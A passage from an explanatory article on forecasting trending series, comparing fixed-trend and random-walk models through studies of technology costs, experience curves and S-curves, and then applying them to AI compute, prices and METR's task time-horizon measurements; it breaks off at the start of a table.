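Here m is the number of past changes, s is a standard deviation estimated from the cosine averages, and t comes from Student's distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are averages. Multiplying by h turns the square root into √(h + h²/m), so the result is Farmer and Lafond's formula with a different estimate of K.

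The general case does not fix the order of integration, the number of times an analyst must difference a series to make it stationary. The order is 0 for the level of a TS series, 1 for a DS series and 2 for a local linear trend. Fractional orders describe shocks that fade more slowly than in any stationary autoregression. Müller and Watson let the growth rate have any order d from −0.4 to 1. If d is 0, the level behaves like a random walk in the long run. If d is 1, the drift wanders, and if d is negative, the level partly returns to trend.

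For American output per head from 1947 to 2014, values of d from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well, so nearly seventy years of data were not enough to distinguish a partial return to trend from mildly persistent growth. Müller and Watson therefore average over all values of d, weighted by how well each fits. They then widen the intervals until they have at least the stated coverage for every process in a broader family, including near-unit-root growth and a wandering drift observed with noise. Without this step, coverage of a 90% interval could fall to 81%.

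For output, the widening mostly lowers the bottom of the interval. The 90% interval for average growth over 25 years is 0.9% to 3.0% a year if growth is independent, and −0.3% to 3.0% after the widening. For inflation, which is much more persistent, the interval is 1.4% to 5.7% before the widening and −2.6% to 6.8% after it.

Müller and Watson also tested the method on long daily financial series, using 260 days of data to forecast the average over the next 130. For the three-month Treasury bill rate, 90% intervals that assumed no persistence contained the outcome 24% of the time, compared with 85% for the widened intervals. Lunsford and West cite less favorable evidence from *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020), where tests on daily data gave mixed results for 90% intervals, with more accurate coverage at shorter horizons.

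The method can also produce intervals that are far too wide. With data for 1901–46, the 67% interval for average growth in output per head over the next 46 years would have been 0.1–3.7% a year. Output became much less volatile after the war, and an interval based on that lower volatility would have been only 1.3–2.4%. Actual growth was 2.1%, within both intervals.

Müller and Watson set a lower limit of −0.4 on d, which excludes a TS series with independent deviations because its growth has d = −1. They remain agnostic about how far the drift wanders but rule out a quick, complete return to a fixed line.

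Short records are the larger obstacle. For their shortest samples, which had 48 years of data, Lunsford and West used eight cosine averages, or one for every six observations. The same ratio gives two or three averages for 15 yearly changes. In the 16-observation example, even if the forecaster assumes independent growth, using Student's t with so few degrees of freedom raises the ten-year factor from 11 to about 50 with three averages and about 190 with two. In addition, d can barely be estimated from two or three averages, so the prior determines the answer. Even 30 observations would give only five averages.

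### Averaging forecasts with and without a unit root

A forecaster can also keep both of the original models and average their forecasts:

combined forecast = w·(trend forecast) + (1 − w)·(unit-root forecast)

In the example of a series that came in at 80, the year 5 forecasts from TS with independent deviations and from DS average to 144 when they are weighted equally in logarithms. The unobserved-components model gives the same forecast when g is one half.

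Hansen chooses w with the Mallows criterion, which adds a penalty for each estimated coefficient to the sum of squared errors. The trend model has two more coefficients than the unit-root model. With F as the standard (Wald) statistic for how much those two coefficients improve the fit, the criterion works out to

w = 1 − 2/F, or 0 if F is below 2

An F of 8 therefore gives the trend model a weight of 0.75. Choosing between the models with a joint test of the two coefficients would instead put all the weight on the unit-root model, because the test rejects a unit root at the 5% level only when F is above about 12.5.

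In Hansen's calculations for one-step forecasts, pretesting with the Dickey–Fuller test had higher risk than always estimating the trend model, except when c was very close to 0. He argues that Diebold and Kilian missed this because they concentrated on very small and very large values of c, though he acknowledges that they were mainly interested in long horizons. However, their simulations also found that pretesting sometimes did worse at intermediate coefficients. Averaging had lower risk than the trend model throughout Hansen's comparison.

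However, Mallows weights do not favor the unit root. Hansen's figures imply that F averages about 6.3 in large samples when the series is a random walk, and an F of 6.3 gives the trend model a weight of 0.68. That weight may be acceptable for next year's forecast, but a long-horizon forecast would include a large return to a trend that does not exist.

In *Multistep Forecast Averaging with Stochastic and Deterministic Trends*, Kejriwal, Nguyen and Yu (2023) instead choose the weights from past forecasting performance. They recreate the forecasts each model would have made at earlier dates and pick the weights that would have minimized the total squared error. They tested this and two other weighting schemes on 123 monthly American economic series, forecasting 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead from 1970 to 2018. The first forecasts used about 120 months of data.

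They compared forecast averages that included unit-root models with averages of only models without a unit root, which differed in their number of lags. At one month ahead, including the unit-root models reduced the mean squared error for 95% of the series with Mallows weights, 81% with cross-validation weights and 79% with weights from past forecast errors. The pattern was similar at longer horizons. Averaging also tended to beat picking the single best model, though with weights from past errors the share of series for which it did better fell from 77% at one month ahead to 65% at twelve.

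The longest forecasts in this test covered only about a tenth of the length of the first estimation sample, so the results provide little evidence about ten-year forecasts from 16 annual observations. Kejriwal and colleagues also found that about 20 observations should come before the first recreated forecast. A series of 20 would therefore leave no past forecast errors to learn from, and a series of 30 would leave only six heavily overlapping errors at a five-year horizon.

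Their method does not yet produce forecast intervals. A forecaster can construct them by assigning a probability to each model and combining the two forecast distributions, which is different from averaging the widths of the two intervals. If both models have the same central forecast, the ten-year 95% factors for the 16-observation example are as follows.

| Probability of the random walk | Ten-year 95% factor |
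|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 4.1 |
| 50% | 7.5 |
| 100% | 11 |

Giving the random walk even a 20% probability more than doubles the factor, because that model produces nearly all of the outcomes far from the center. Unit-root tests on 16 observations help little in setting this probability, so it has to come mainly from evidence outside the series, such as how well each model has forecast similar series.

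## Evidence from technology costs

A cost series of 15 or 20 years is too short to show whether its shocks last. Researchers have tried to overcome this by pooling data on dozens of technologies, assuming that all follow the same kind of process but with different rates of progress and volatility. The pooled tests are good evidence on the size of technology forecast errors, but much weaker evidence on whether shocks are strictly permanent.

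Most forecasters take the inflation-adjusted price of a standard unit, such as a watt of solar capacity, regress its logarithm on time, and extend the fitted line. This exponential trend is often called Moore's law, although Gordon Moore's prediction was about the number of transistors on a chip. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, lists it alongside experience curves, which relate cost to production, and S-curves, which level off at a ceiling. A regression on time treats deviations from the trend as independent, so it is the simplest trend-stationary model.

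### Fitted lines for 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested this practice in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual data each. For each past date, they fitted a formula by least squares to the data available then and forecast the years that followed.

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas for forecasting technology costs. Moore's law makes cost depend on time, Wright's law on cumulative production, and Goddard's law on annual production. Two more formulas combine Wright's law with one of the other two, and the last is Wright's law with a one-year lag. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. The other five formulas all had large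 errors one year ahead, and the errors grew with the forecast horizon.

A forecast that starts on the fitted line and ignores the latest observation should have large errors at short horizons. Nagy and colleagues considered moving the line to pass through the last data point, which would have turned Moore's law into a random walk with drift. They kept the fitted line because earlier work had presented the laws that way and because it gave more stable errors.

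Their solar forecast shows the effect of this choice. The data end in 2009, after several years in which expensive materials had kept the cost of solar electricity above its trend. The forecast for the following year drops sharply, back to the trend line, whereas a random walk with drift would have predicted an ordinary decline from the inflated price. Industry experts also expected the high costs to be short-lived, and solar module prices did fall steeply once the silicon shortage ended. The fixed trend gave the better forecast after this shock, for much the same reason that Krugman gave in the argument over the 2009 recession. People who knew the cause had grounds to expect it to pass.

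### Random walks for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond repeated the exercise on a similar dataset, using the random walk with drift. They began with 66 technologies, most of them chemicals, and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record. The dropped technologies included crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity.

For each of the remaining 53, they estimated the drift and K from the five yearly changes in a window of six consecutive years, then forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead. They moved the window forward a year at a time and repeated the process, which produced 6,391 hindcasts.

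An error of 10% is large for American milk, with a K of 0.02, and negligible for DNA sequencing, with a K of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the K estimated in the same window. If every technology is a random walk with independent steps, the average square of this ratio should be

[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] · (h + h²/m)

The first factor accounts for having to estimate K, and the second is the DS forecast variance formula derived earlier. When m is 5, the first factor equals 2, and the expected value is 2.4 one year ahead, 60 at ten years and 200 at twenty. These values are the same for every technology, so errors for milk and memory chips can go into the same average.

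The hindcasts overlap heavily, so their 6,391 errors contain far less information than the same number of independent errors would. To judge significance, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of copies of the whole dataset. They gave each artificial series the length, drift and volatility of a real one and ran the same forecasts on it. From these simulations they estimated how far the results could differ from the formula by chance if the model were true.

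The errors grew with the horizon roughly as h + h²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent steps would produce, a difference far too large to be due to chance. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, though few series are long enough to test this.

Windows of five changes were useful for testing because they allow many forecasts, but they leave out most of the data. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 changes to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they should if each technology's drift is constant. If drifts wandered a lot, adding older data would eventually make the errors larger. This is some evidence against the wandering-drift model for technology costs, although fewer than a third of the technologies have records long enough for windows of more than 16 changes.

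Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. A straight-line fit across the 53 technologies gives a K of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.1 a year would typically have a K of about 0.1, and one whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year would have a K of about 0.4. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.87, so it can be used to estimate K roughly for a new technology with only a few years of data.

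### Why correlated steps widen the interval

To account for the missing factor of two, Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year's change:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

The shocks v(t) are independent, with variance s². If θ is positive, one disappointing year tends to follow another. A shock changes the level by v at first and eventually by (1 + θ)·v, so with θ at 0.63, its final effect is 1.63 times its initial effect.

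Someone who measures volatility from single yearly changes misses this. The variance of one change is K² = (1 + θ²)·s², but over a long horizon each year adds (1 + θ)²·s² to the variance of the level. The ratio of the two is

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

This ratio is 1 when θ is 0, about 1.5 when θ is 0.25 and 1.9 when θ is 0.63. Over ten years, positively correlated steps cancel each other less than independent steps do, so the level ends up further from the forecast, even though the typical yearly change is no larger.

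A θ of 0.63 reproduced the size of the errors at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years. Direct estimates from the individual series were much lower, with a weighted average of 0.25. One test compared the whole distribution of errors with the theoretical curve. About 20% of the simulated copies of the data deviated from the curve by more than the real data did when θ was 0.63, compared with about 1% or fewer when θ was 0.25.

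The lower figure arises because many of the costs are yearly averages. Averaging alone makes the changes of a random walk correlated, as Holbrook Working showed in 1960. Their first autocorrelation is about 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.27.

The cause of the rest is less clear. Short series tend to give autocorrelation estimates that are too low, and θ probably differs between technologies. Occasional changes in drift would also enlarge the errors, which would raise a θ chosen to match them. The ratio above rises only from 1.8 to its maximum of 2 as θ goes from 0.5 to 1. The figure of 0.63 is therefore best read as a sign that squared errors are nearly twice as large as the naive formula implies, rather than as a precise measurement of how technologies behave.

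Knowing θ helps almost entirely with setting the width of the forecast interval and barely improves the point forecasts. When Farmer and Lafond used the correlation to adjust the forecasts, the errors fell by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar modules, or panels. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from the 33 yearly changes up to 2013.

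Over the 17 years to 2030, the drift lowers the logarithm of the price by 1.7, so the median forecast is 0.82 × e^−1.7, or about $0.15. Their full formula, with θ at 0.63, gives a variance of 1.07 and a standard error of 1.03. The price in 2030 would be above its 2013 level only if the outcome were more than 1.65 standard errors above the forecast, which has a probability of about 5%. With independent steps, the variance would be 0.0225 × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, and the probability would be about 1%.

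The table gives the median and the 95% interval for three dates, in 2013 dollars per watt.

| Year | Median | Interval, independent steps | Interval, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.25–1.01 | 0.20–1.25 |
| 2024 | 0.27 | 0.09–0.84 | 0.06–1.24 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.03–0.67 | 0.02–1.13 |

Prices have fallen faster than the median forecast. At the end of 2024, standard Chinese solar modules sold at the factory for about $0.10 a watt, or roughly $0.08 in 2013 dollars. That is inside the wider forecast interval for 2024 and just below the narrower one. The comparison is rough because Chinese factory prices are lower than the average selling prices Farmer and Lafond used, and overcapacity had pushed the Chinese prices below many manufacturers' costs. A like-for-like figure would probably be closer to the median.

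A forecast from a fixed trend line would have done much worse. If a forecaster had attributed the same yearly volatility to independent deviations from a line, the 95% interval for 2024 would have extended only a factor of about 1.3 either side of the forecast. For that interval to contain $0.08, the line would have had to be more than 60% below the actual price in 2013. The technology's costs returned to the line after 2009 but then fell well below it.

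### Testing the claim that the random walk is better

Farmer and Lafond call the DS model "superior, both for forecasting and for statistical testing". They report that it forecast more accurately on average than a regression on time, especially at short horizons. This supports using it for short forecasts, but it is not evidence of a unit root, because starting from the latest observation improves short forecasts of any series whose deviations take years to fade.

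They did not rely on unit-root tests, because most of the series are far too short. Their main statistical evidence is the growth of the errors, but the five-change windows seriously limit this evidence. The next table shows their method's expected squared error, in units of K², for four processes. For simplicity, it leaves out the error in estimating K and the correlation between steps.

| Years ahead | Random walk | TS, coefficient 0.9 | TS, coefficient 0.5 | TS, independent |
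|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 20 | 100 | 89 | 41 | 21 |

The first two columns are nearly the same. Because the window is so short, most of the error at long horizons comes from the badly estimated drift, and over five years a slowly returning series behaves much like a random walk. The actual errors were about twice those in the first column, so neither independent deviations from a fixed line nor deviations that halve each year can explain them. Costs could still return to a fixed line over a decade or so.

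Longer windows better distinguish a random walk from a trend-stationary (TS) process. With a window of 16 changes, the expected values at twenty years are 45 for the random walk and 30 for the TS process with a coefficient of 0.9. But only five of the 53 series are long enough for even one such forecast.

Some individual estimates of θ support a fixed trend line. If yearly deviations from a fixed line are independent, θ is exactly −1, because each deviation reverses in the next year's change. Five of the 53 technologies have an estimate of −1.00: beer, phenol, paraxylene, carbon black and sorbitol. Farmer and Lafond treated estimates near 1 or −1 as signs of a faulty model or estimate and excluded all eight such estimates from their average. Including them lowers the simple average from 0.27 to about 0.19. The five series are weak evidence for a fixed line, because they have only 8 to 18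 observations and short series often produce estimates of −1 by chance.

The same pattern is more common among the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond excluded. Four of them have an estimate of −1.00, including corn and refined sugar, which each have 34 years of data. That makes sense for crops, since a bad harvest raises prices for only a year or two. A dataset restricted to improving technologies contains fewer series of this kind.

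The selection may also make the intervals too narrow for a technology whose future progress is in doubt. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at the whole record, including the years they then forecast. A forecaster in the past would not have known which technologies would keep improving. Some of those whose progress stalled or reversed would have produced large errors, and these errors are missing from the results.

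A few long series also supply a disproportionate share of the hindcasts. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391, or about a fifth. The overall pattern did not change when Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight or when they discarded half of the technologies at random.

They said they could not tell whether the model was well specified. A single θ for all technologies is probably wrong, but the time series are too short to estimate a separate one for each. Few other researchers have checked the result. Either Farmer or Lafond co-wrote each of the large tests described here, and Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, synthesizes a decade of work on such models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Several of the tests also use the same database, so their results agree partly because they share data.

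Forecasters can still use the intervals. A random walk with correlated steps reproduced the size of the forecast errors at horizons of up to 20 years, which matters more for setting an interval than whether the shocks would have faded after 50 years.

### When an industry plans to a fixed date

The solar example suggests that the cause of a shock determines whether it fades. Some industries may have a lasting reason to make up delays. From the early 1990s until 2016, semiconductor companies published joint roadmaps with targets for each generation of chips up to about 15 years ahead. Chipmakers, equipment manufacturers and materials suppliers could prepare for the same dates.

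Suppose a chipmaker finishes one generation a year late. Its suppliers have meanwhile been working on the tools for the next generation, and those tools will be ready on the original date. The chipmaker also knows that its competitors are aiming for that date, so it has the means and the motive to catch up. If the whole industry behaves this way, the roadmap is a fixed function of time and delays are temporary, as the TS model assumes.

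The price data give this argument little support. If half of any gap closed each year, the first autocorrelation of the yearly changes would be −0.25. Farmer and Lafond's estimates of θ imply autocorrelations of about 0.18 for transistors and 0.14 for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. With 36 or 37 yearly changes per technology, the standard error is about 0.16, so gaps are unlikely to close that fast for either technology. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, the expected autocorrelation would be −0.05, which the data cannot rule out.

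This is a weak test of the argument, because roadmaps set technical targets, not prices. Memory prices swing with shortages and gluts even when the technology is on schedule. Much of both records also predates the roadmaps.

A more basic problem is that the industry can change the roadmap. Its editions repeatedly postponed extreme-ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing finer circuits, before manufacturers adopted it. When a missed target leads to a new set of dates, the delay becomes permanent. Forecasters can judge how to use a roadmap by comparing old editions with what happened. A fixed trend line is reasonable if the industry missed targets but later returned to the original schedule, but if each edition starts from the latest position and projects the usual rate of progress, the roadmap is a DS forecast.

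### Costs as a function of production

Wright's law offers a different fixed line, with the logarithm of cumulative production on the horizontal axis instead of time. Analysts usually estimate it in levels, which assumes that cost always returns to the curve. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated it in yearly changes for 51 technologies:

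y(t) − y(t−1) = ω·[x(t) − x(t−1)] + n(t)

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω is the slope of the experience curve. Shocks accumulate, so cost can drift away from the curve and stay away.

Lafond and colleagues offered three informal checks in favor of this version. In about half of the cases, the regression in levels had a Durbin–Watson statistic lower than its R², a warning sign of a spurious fit. The residuals of the level regression generally had a higher variance, and Dickey–Fuller tests on them generally did not show that cost returned to the curve. The last check is weak because, as Lafond and colleagues also note, such tests have little power in short series. They describe their checks as less than rigorous.

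Even if cost did always return to its experience curve, it would not follow that cost returns to a fixed line in time. Suppose that production is a random walk with drift. A recession that permanently lowers production also permanently delays the experience that the industry accumulates, and cost stays above its old path in calendar time. The same series can then be stationary around a curve in production and have a unit root when plotted against the year. (Econometricians call two such series cointegrated.)

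Lafond and colleagues' hindcasts with Wright's law used the actual future values of cumulative production, which no real forecaster would have. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. Cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that it is almost a substitute for time. If the logarithm of production grows by an average of 0.1 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.1, their approximation gives a standard deviation of only about 0.022 for growth in the logarithm of cumulative production. For solar modules, the two laws gave almost identical forecasts, with yearly declines of 0.1209 and 0.1213.

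Other researchers disagree about which law is better. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth in which experience curves were far better than a time trend. They also cite Christopher Magee and co-authors, who found that costs fell exponentially in areas where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

The choice of law matters most when someone can change production. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues applied probabilistic forecasts of this kind to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, and concluded that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continued reliance on fossil fuels. That conclusion depends on increased production causing costs to fall. A correlation between the two doesn't establish this, because lower prices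 also increase demand and therefore production.

Experience curves can break too. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, reports a nearly perfect fit to Wright's law, but its test suggests that costs began to fall faster with experience around 2010. Its central scenario assumes that payload keeps growing at its 2010–2025 rate of 13.3% a year, which would reduce the cost of launching a kilogram from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. The slope could change again, as with Perron's trend breaks in economic output.

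### When growth approaches a ceiling

The spread of a technology eventually slows as its market fills up, whereas all the models so far let progress continue at the same average rate forever. In an S-curve, adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at a ceiling. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had very similar shapes. Forecasts from their preferred curve, which is asymmetric, were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead and at only 5% of final adoption.

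The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate from early data, when the curve still looks like an exponential. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that standard methods put the ceiling too low on average, sometimes even after 30% of the curve was visible. A forecaster who replaces a trend that never levels off with a fitted S-curve may therefore predict too little growth instead of too much. Wagenvoort and colleagues reduce the problem by using the shapes of the 120 earlier curves, but much uncertainty remains. Their 90% interval for the world's solar energy supply in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, with a median of about 85.

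A ceiling also makes temporary and permanent shocks harder to tell apart. Suppose a technology on a symmetric S-curve suffers a 20% setback when very few people have adopted it, and then resumes its normal growth. It reaches every later stage of adoption late by the same amount of time, as in a DS model. But adoption is 44% when it would have been 50%, and 98.8% when it would have been 99%, so the shortfall almost vanishes near the ceiling. Early data would favor a random walk, while later data would look like a return to a fixed level.

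These studies measure adoption, which Wright's law connects to cost. Lafond and colleagues' figures for solar modules imply that cost falls by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. If production kept growing at its past rate of about 32% a year in logarithms, cost would fall by about 70% per decade. If annual production stopped growing today, cumulative production would still rise, but each doubling would take longer than the last. Cost would then fall by about 45% in the first decade and 20% in the second. A forecast based on a constant drift or a fixed line would miss this slowdown, however well it had performed while the market was growing.

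## Which model suits AI compute, prices and capabilities

Nobody appears to have published a unit-root test on AI training compute, AI prices or AI capabilities, or compared a random walk with a fixed trend line on any of these series. The closest evidence is Farmer and Lafond's work on transistors, memory chips and other technologies. For AI, the choice of model rests partly on what causes the shocks in each series and partly on a few measurements with large errors.

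### What a shock is, and what might undo it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For leading models, it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That is 2.0 to 2.6 doublings a year. A shortage of chips or a data center that opens late would push compute below that path.

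Whether a developer's stock of AI chips recovers from a shortage depends on how the developer decides what to buy next. Suppose a developer plans to double its stock every year, and a shortage leaves it 20% below plan. If the developer still buys the planned number of chips each year, the number missing stays the same while the total grows. The shortfall is 10% after one year and 5% after two, so the shock fades as in a trend-stationary model. But the developer may buy in proportion to what it already has, for example because its chips earn the revenue that pays for the next ones. Then the stock doubles from the lower level and stays 20% below plan permanently, as in a difference-stationary model.

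Contracts and construction schedules fix many compute purchases a year or two ahead, which helps a delayed project catch up. Further ahead, budgets depend on revenue and investors' confidence, which won't necessarily keep compute growing at its 2010s rate, so the random walk is the more natural model for compute at horizons of several years.

A hardware shortage is a temporary shock that raises the price of computing power until suppliers expand, much as expensive silicon held up the cost of solar electricity before 2009. A better chip design lowers the price permanently, because chipmakers retain the knowledge of how to make it.

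Inference prices, which developers charge for running a trained model, also reflect both permanent and temporary shocks. A method that gets the same answer with less arithmetic lowers the price permanently once competitors copy it, while a promotional discount may last a few months. Both price series therefore resemble the unobserved-components model, with a moving level and temporary deviations from it. An analyst who records only the lowest price so far for a given quality of answer will miss some of the temporary shocks, because the recorded price can never rise.

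Capability series depend on tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, estimates that the best models improve by 0.55 index units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It extends that rate for three years to forecast a gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028.

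METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task time horizon instead. It times skilled people on mostly software tasks, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the time people took. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The latest addition listed in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from May 2026, is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

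For both measures, a new training method is the clearest permanent shock. After OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how much models gained from training to reason at length, other developers adopted the approach and have kept it. A failed training run is harder to classify. It delays one developer's next model, but research continues and rivals release their own models, so the best score may soon be back where it would have been. A noisy evaluation does not change the true level, and an independent error does not carry over to the next model's score.

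The natural starting point for modelling capabilities, too, is a true level that is subject to mostly permanent shocks and measured with noise. The hard part is estimating how much of the observed variation is noise.

### Why the standard tests do not work here

A Dickey–Fuller test needs a fairly long series of equally spaced observations, all measured the same way, and METR's series meets none of these conditions. Version 1.1 of METR's estimates, released in January (METR 2026), included 14 re-estimated models, 11 of which were the best available when they came out.

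AI models are also released at irregular intervals. In the example below, the gaps range from 51 to 713 days. If half of any deviation from trend survives for a year, 91% survives a gap of 51 days and 26% survives a gap of 713 days. The Dickey–Fuller regression uses the same persistence coefficient for every gap, so it cannot match both figures.

Forecasters often keep only the models that set a record, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does for its forecast. The resulting series never falls. If a model lands one doubling above a trend of 2.4 doublings a year, the series returns to trend by going five months without a new record. A test based on the size of each change can easily miss this.

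Choosing the record-holders also tends to select measurements that are too high by chance. Suppose five models are equally capable and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest of the five measurements will on average be about 0.6 doublings, or 50%, too high. A constant bias would not affect the slope, but this bias grows when developers release more models or when the measurements get noisier, which makes progress look faster than it is.

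Changes to the benchmark are also a problem because they alter the estimates for existing models. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models that have estimates from both versions and found that each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39).

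The revision therefore made progress look faster. Costa's slope alone would shorten METR's old doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to about 137, most of the way to the new figure of 131. METR regards the new suite as an improvement, so the faster rate may be closer to the truth. But METR's full series from 2019 combines old estimates for the earliest models with new estimates for the rest, which can create a bend that looks like a break in the trend.

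The horizon estimates for many AI models also share errors, because the models attempt the same tasks. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. In a March study of its method, METR (2026) found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. If the longest tasks are shorter than METR thinks, its horizon estimate for every strong model is too long. Testing another model on the same tasks repeats the error, so the error can look like a permanent shock.

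Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, found signs of shared error in METR's original data. After he subtracted the success rates that METR's curves predict, the remaining errors were correlated within blocks of models. The simple unobserved-components model is therefore also only an approximation, because its noise is independent from one observation to the next.

Running the same tasks more often adds little information. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when a model attempts a task several times, the attempts all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. More tasks would help, but *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks in the original suite that are between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025.

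Nguyen and Fithian also question whether every doubling is the same size. In their model, the difficulty of a task for AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A random walk with a constant K, by contrast, assumes that shocks have the same typical size everywhere on the scale. But they also find that METR-style estimates are almost identical to a rescaled measure of general ability on the tasks, so the estimates may track progress well even where the minutes attached to them are wrong.

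### Fitting a random walk to uneven dates

Irregular dates are the easiest of these problems to solve. In a random walk, the variance of a change is proportional to the length of the gap. With Δ(i) as the gap in years before observation i, the change over that gap is

y(i) − y(i−1) = μ·Δ(i) + shock(i), where the shock has variance K²·Δ(i)

Weighting each change according to its variance gives a simple estimate of the drift, in which the middle observations cancel as they did for yearly data:

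estimated drift = (last value − first value) / L

Here L is the length of the record in years. The surprise in each change is the part that the drift does not explain. Dividing its square by the gap makes short and long gaps comparable:

estimated K² = [sum of surprise(i)² / Δ(i)] / (m − 1)

If the drift of a random walk is estimated from L years of data, the variance of a forecast h years ahead is K²·(h + h²/L), where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Data on more AI models released within those L years improve the estimate of K but not the estimate of the drift.

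The next table applies this to five models from METR's January estimates, with y measured in doublings. GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 are from OpenAI, and the two Claude models are from Anthropic. The first model dates from March 2023 and the last from November 2025, so L is 2.7 years.

| Model | Days since previous | Horizon, minutes | Change, doublings | Expected change | Surprise | Share of estimated K² |
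|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 3.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 60 | 4.10 | 4.71 | −0.61 | 5% |
| o3 | 51 | 121 | 1.01 | 0.34 | +0.68 | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 113 | 214 | 0.82 | 0.75 | +0.08 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 320 | 0.58 | 0.72 | −0.14 | 2% |

The drift is 2.41 doublings a year, or one every 151 days, and K is 1.09 doublings for a one-year step. Almost all of K comes from the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. The surprise over those days is similar in size to the previous one, but the gap is one-fourteenth as long.

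Leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet removes the 51-day gap and lowers K from 1.09 to 0.21. The constant-drift path from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 passes through 92 minutes on the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's 95% interval for that model is 32 to 106 minutes, so it may have been on the path.

METR's intervals imply measurement errors with a standard deviation of about 0.44 doublings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.37 for o3. If those errors are independent, the difference between the two models has a standard error of 0.57. A surprise of about 0.7 doublings is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, so noise could easily produce it without any shock to true capabilities. METR says comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models' results are correlated. But even if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the surprise is only about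 1.7 standard errors from zero.

The scaling makes this worse. Noise adds the same variance to a change however long the gap is, but the formula divides by the gap in years, as if all the variation had accumulated over time. For a gap of 51 days, this multiplies the noise variance by about seven. If true capabilities had followed a fixed line exactly, with no random walk, measurement errors of the size METR reports would typically produce an apparent K of about 1.4 from these dates, or about 1.0 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. The actual estimate of 1.09 is in the same range. These five rows therefore contain no clear evidence of permanent shocks, but they cannot rule out large ones.

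The random walk and the trend line give almost the same point forecast of METR's time horizon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days after the last observation in the data. For that date, the random walk predicts a horizon of 7.5 hours, and a line fitted by least squares predicts 7.1 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, which is 1.4 standard errors above the random-walk forecast and 1.8 above the line. With so few observations, neither difference is large enough to reject either model.

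### Did the horizon return to its old line?

In METR's original trend, for 2019 to early 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. The trend can be extended with a line that starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 and doubles every 207 days. If the series is stationary around that line, models above it should be followed by models closer to it.

| Model and date | Line, hours | Measured, hours | Measured ÷ line |
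|---|---|---|---|
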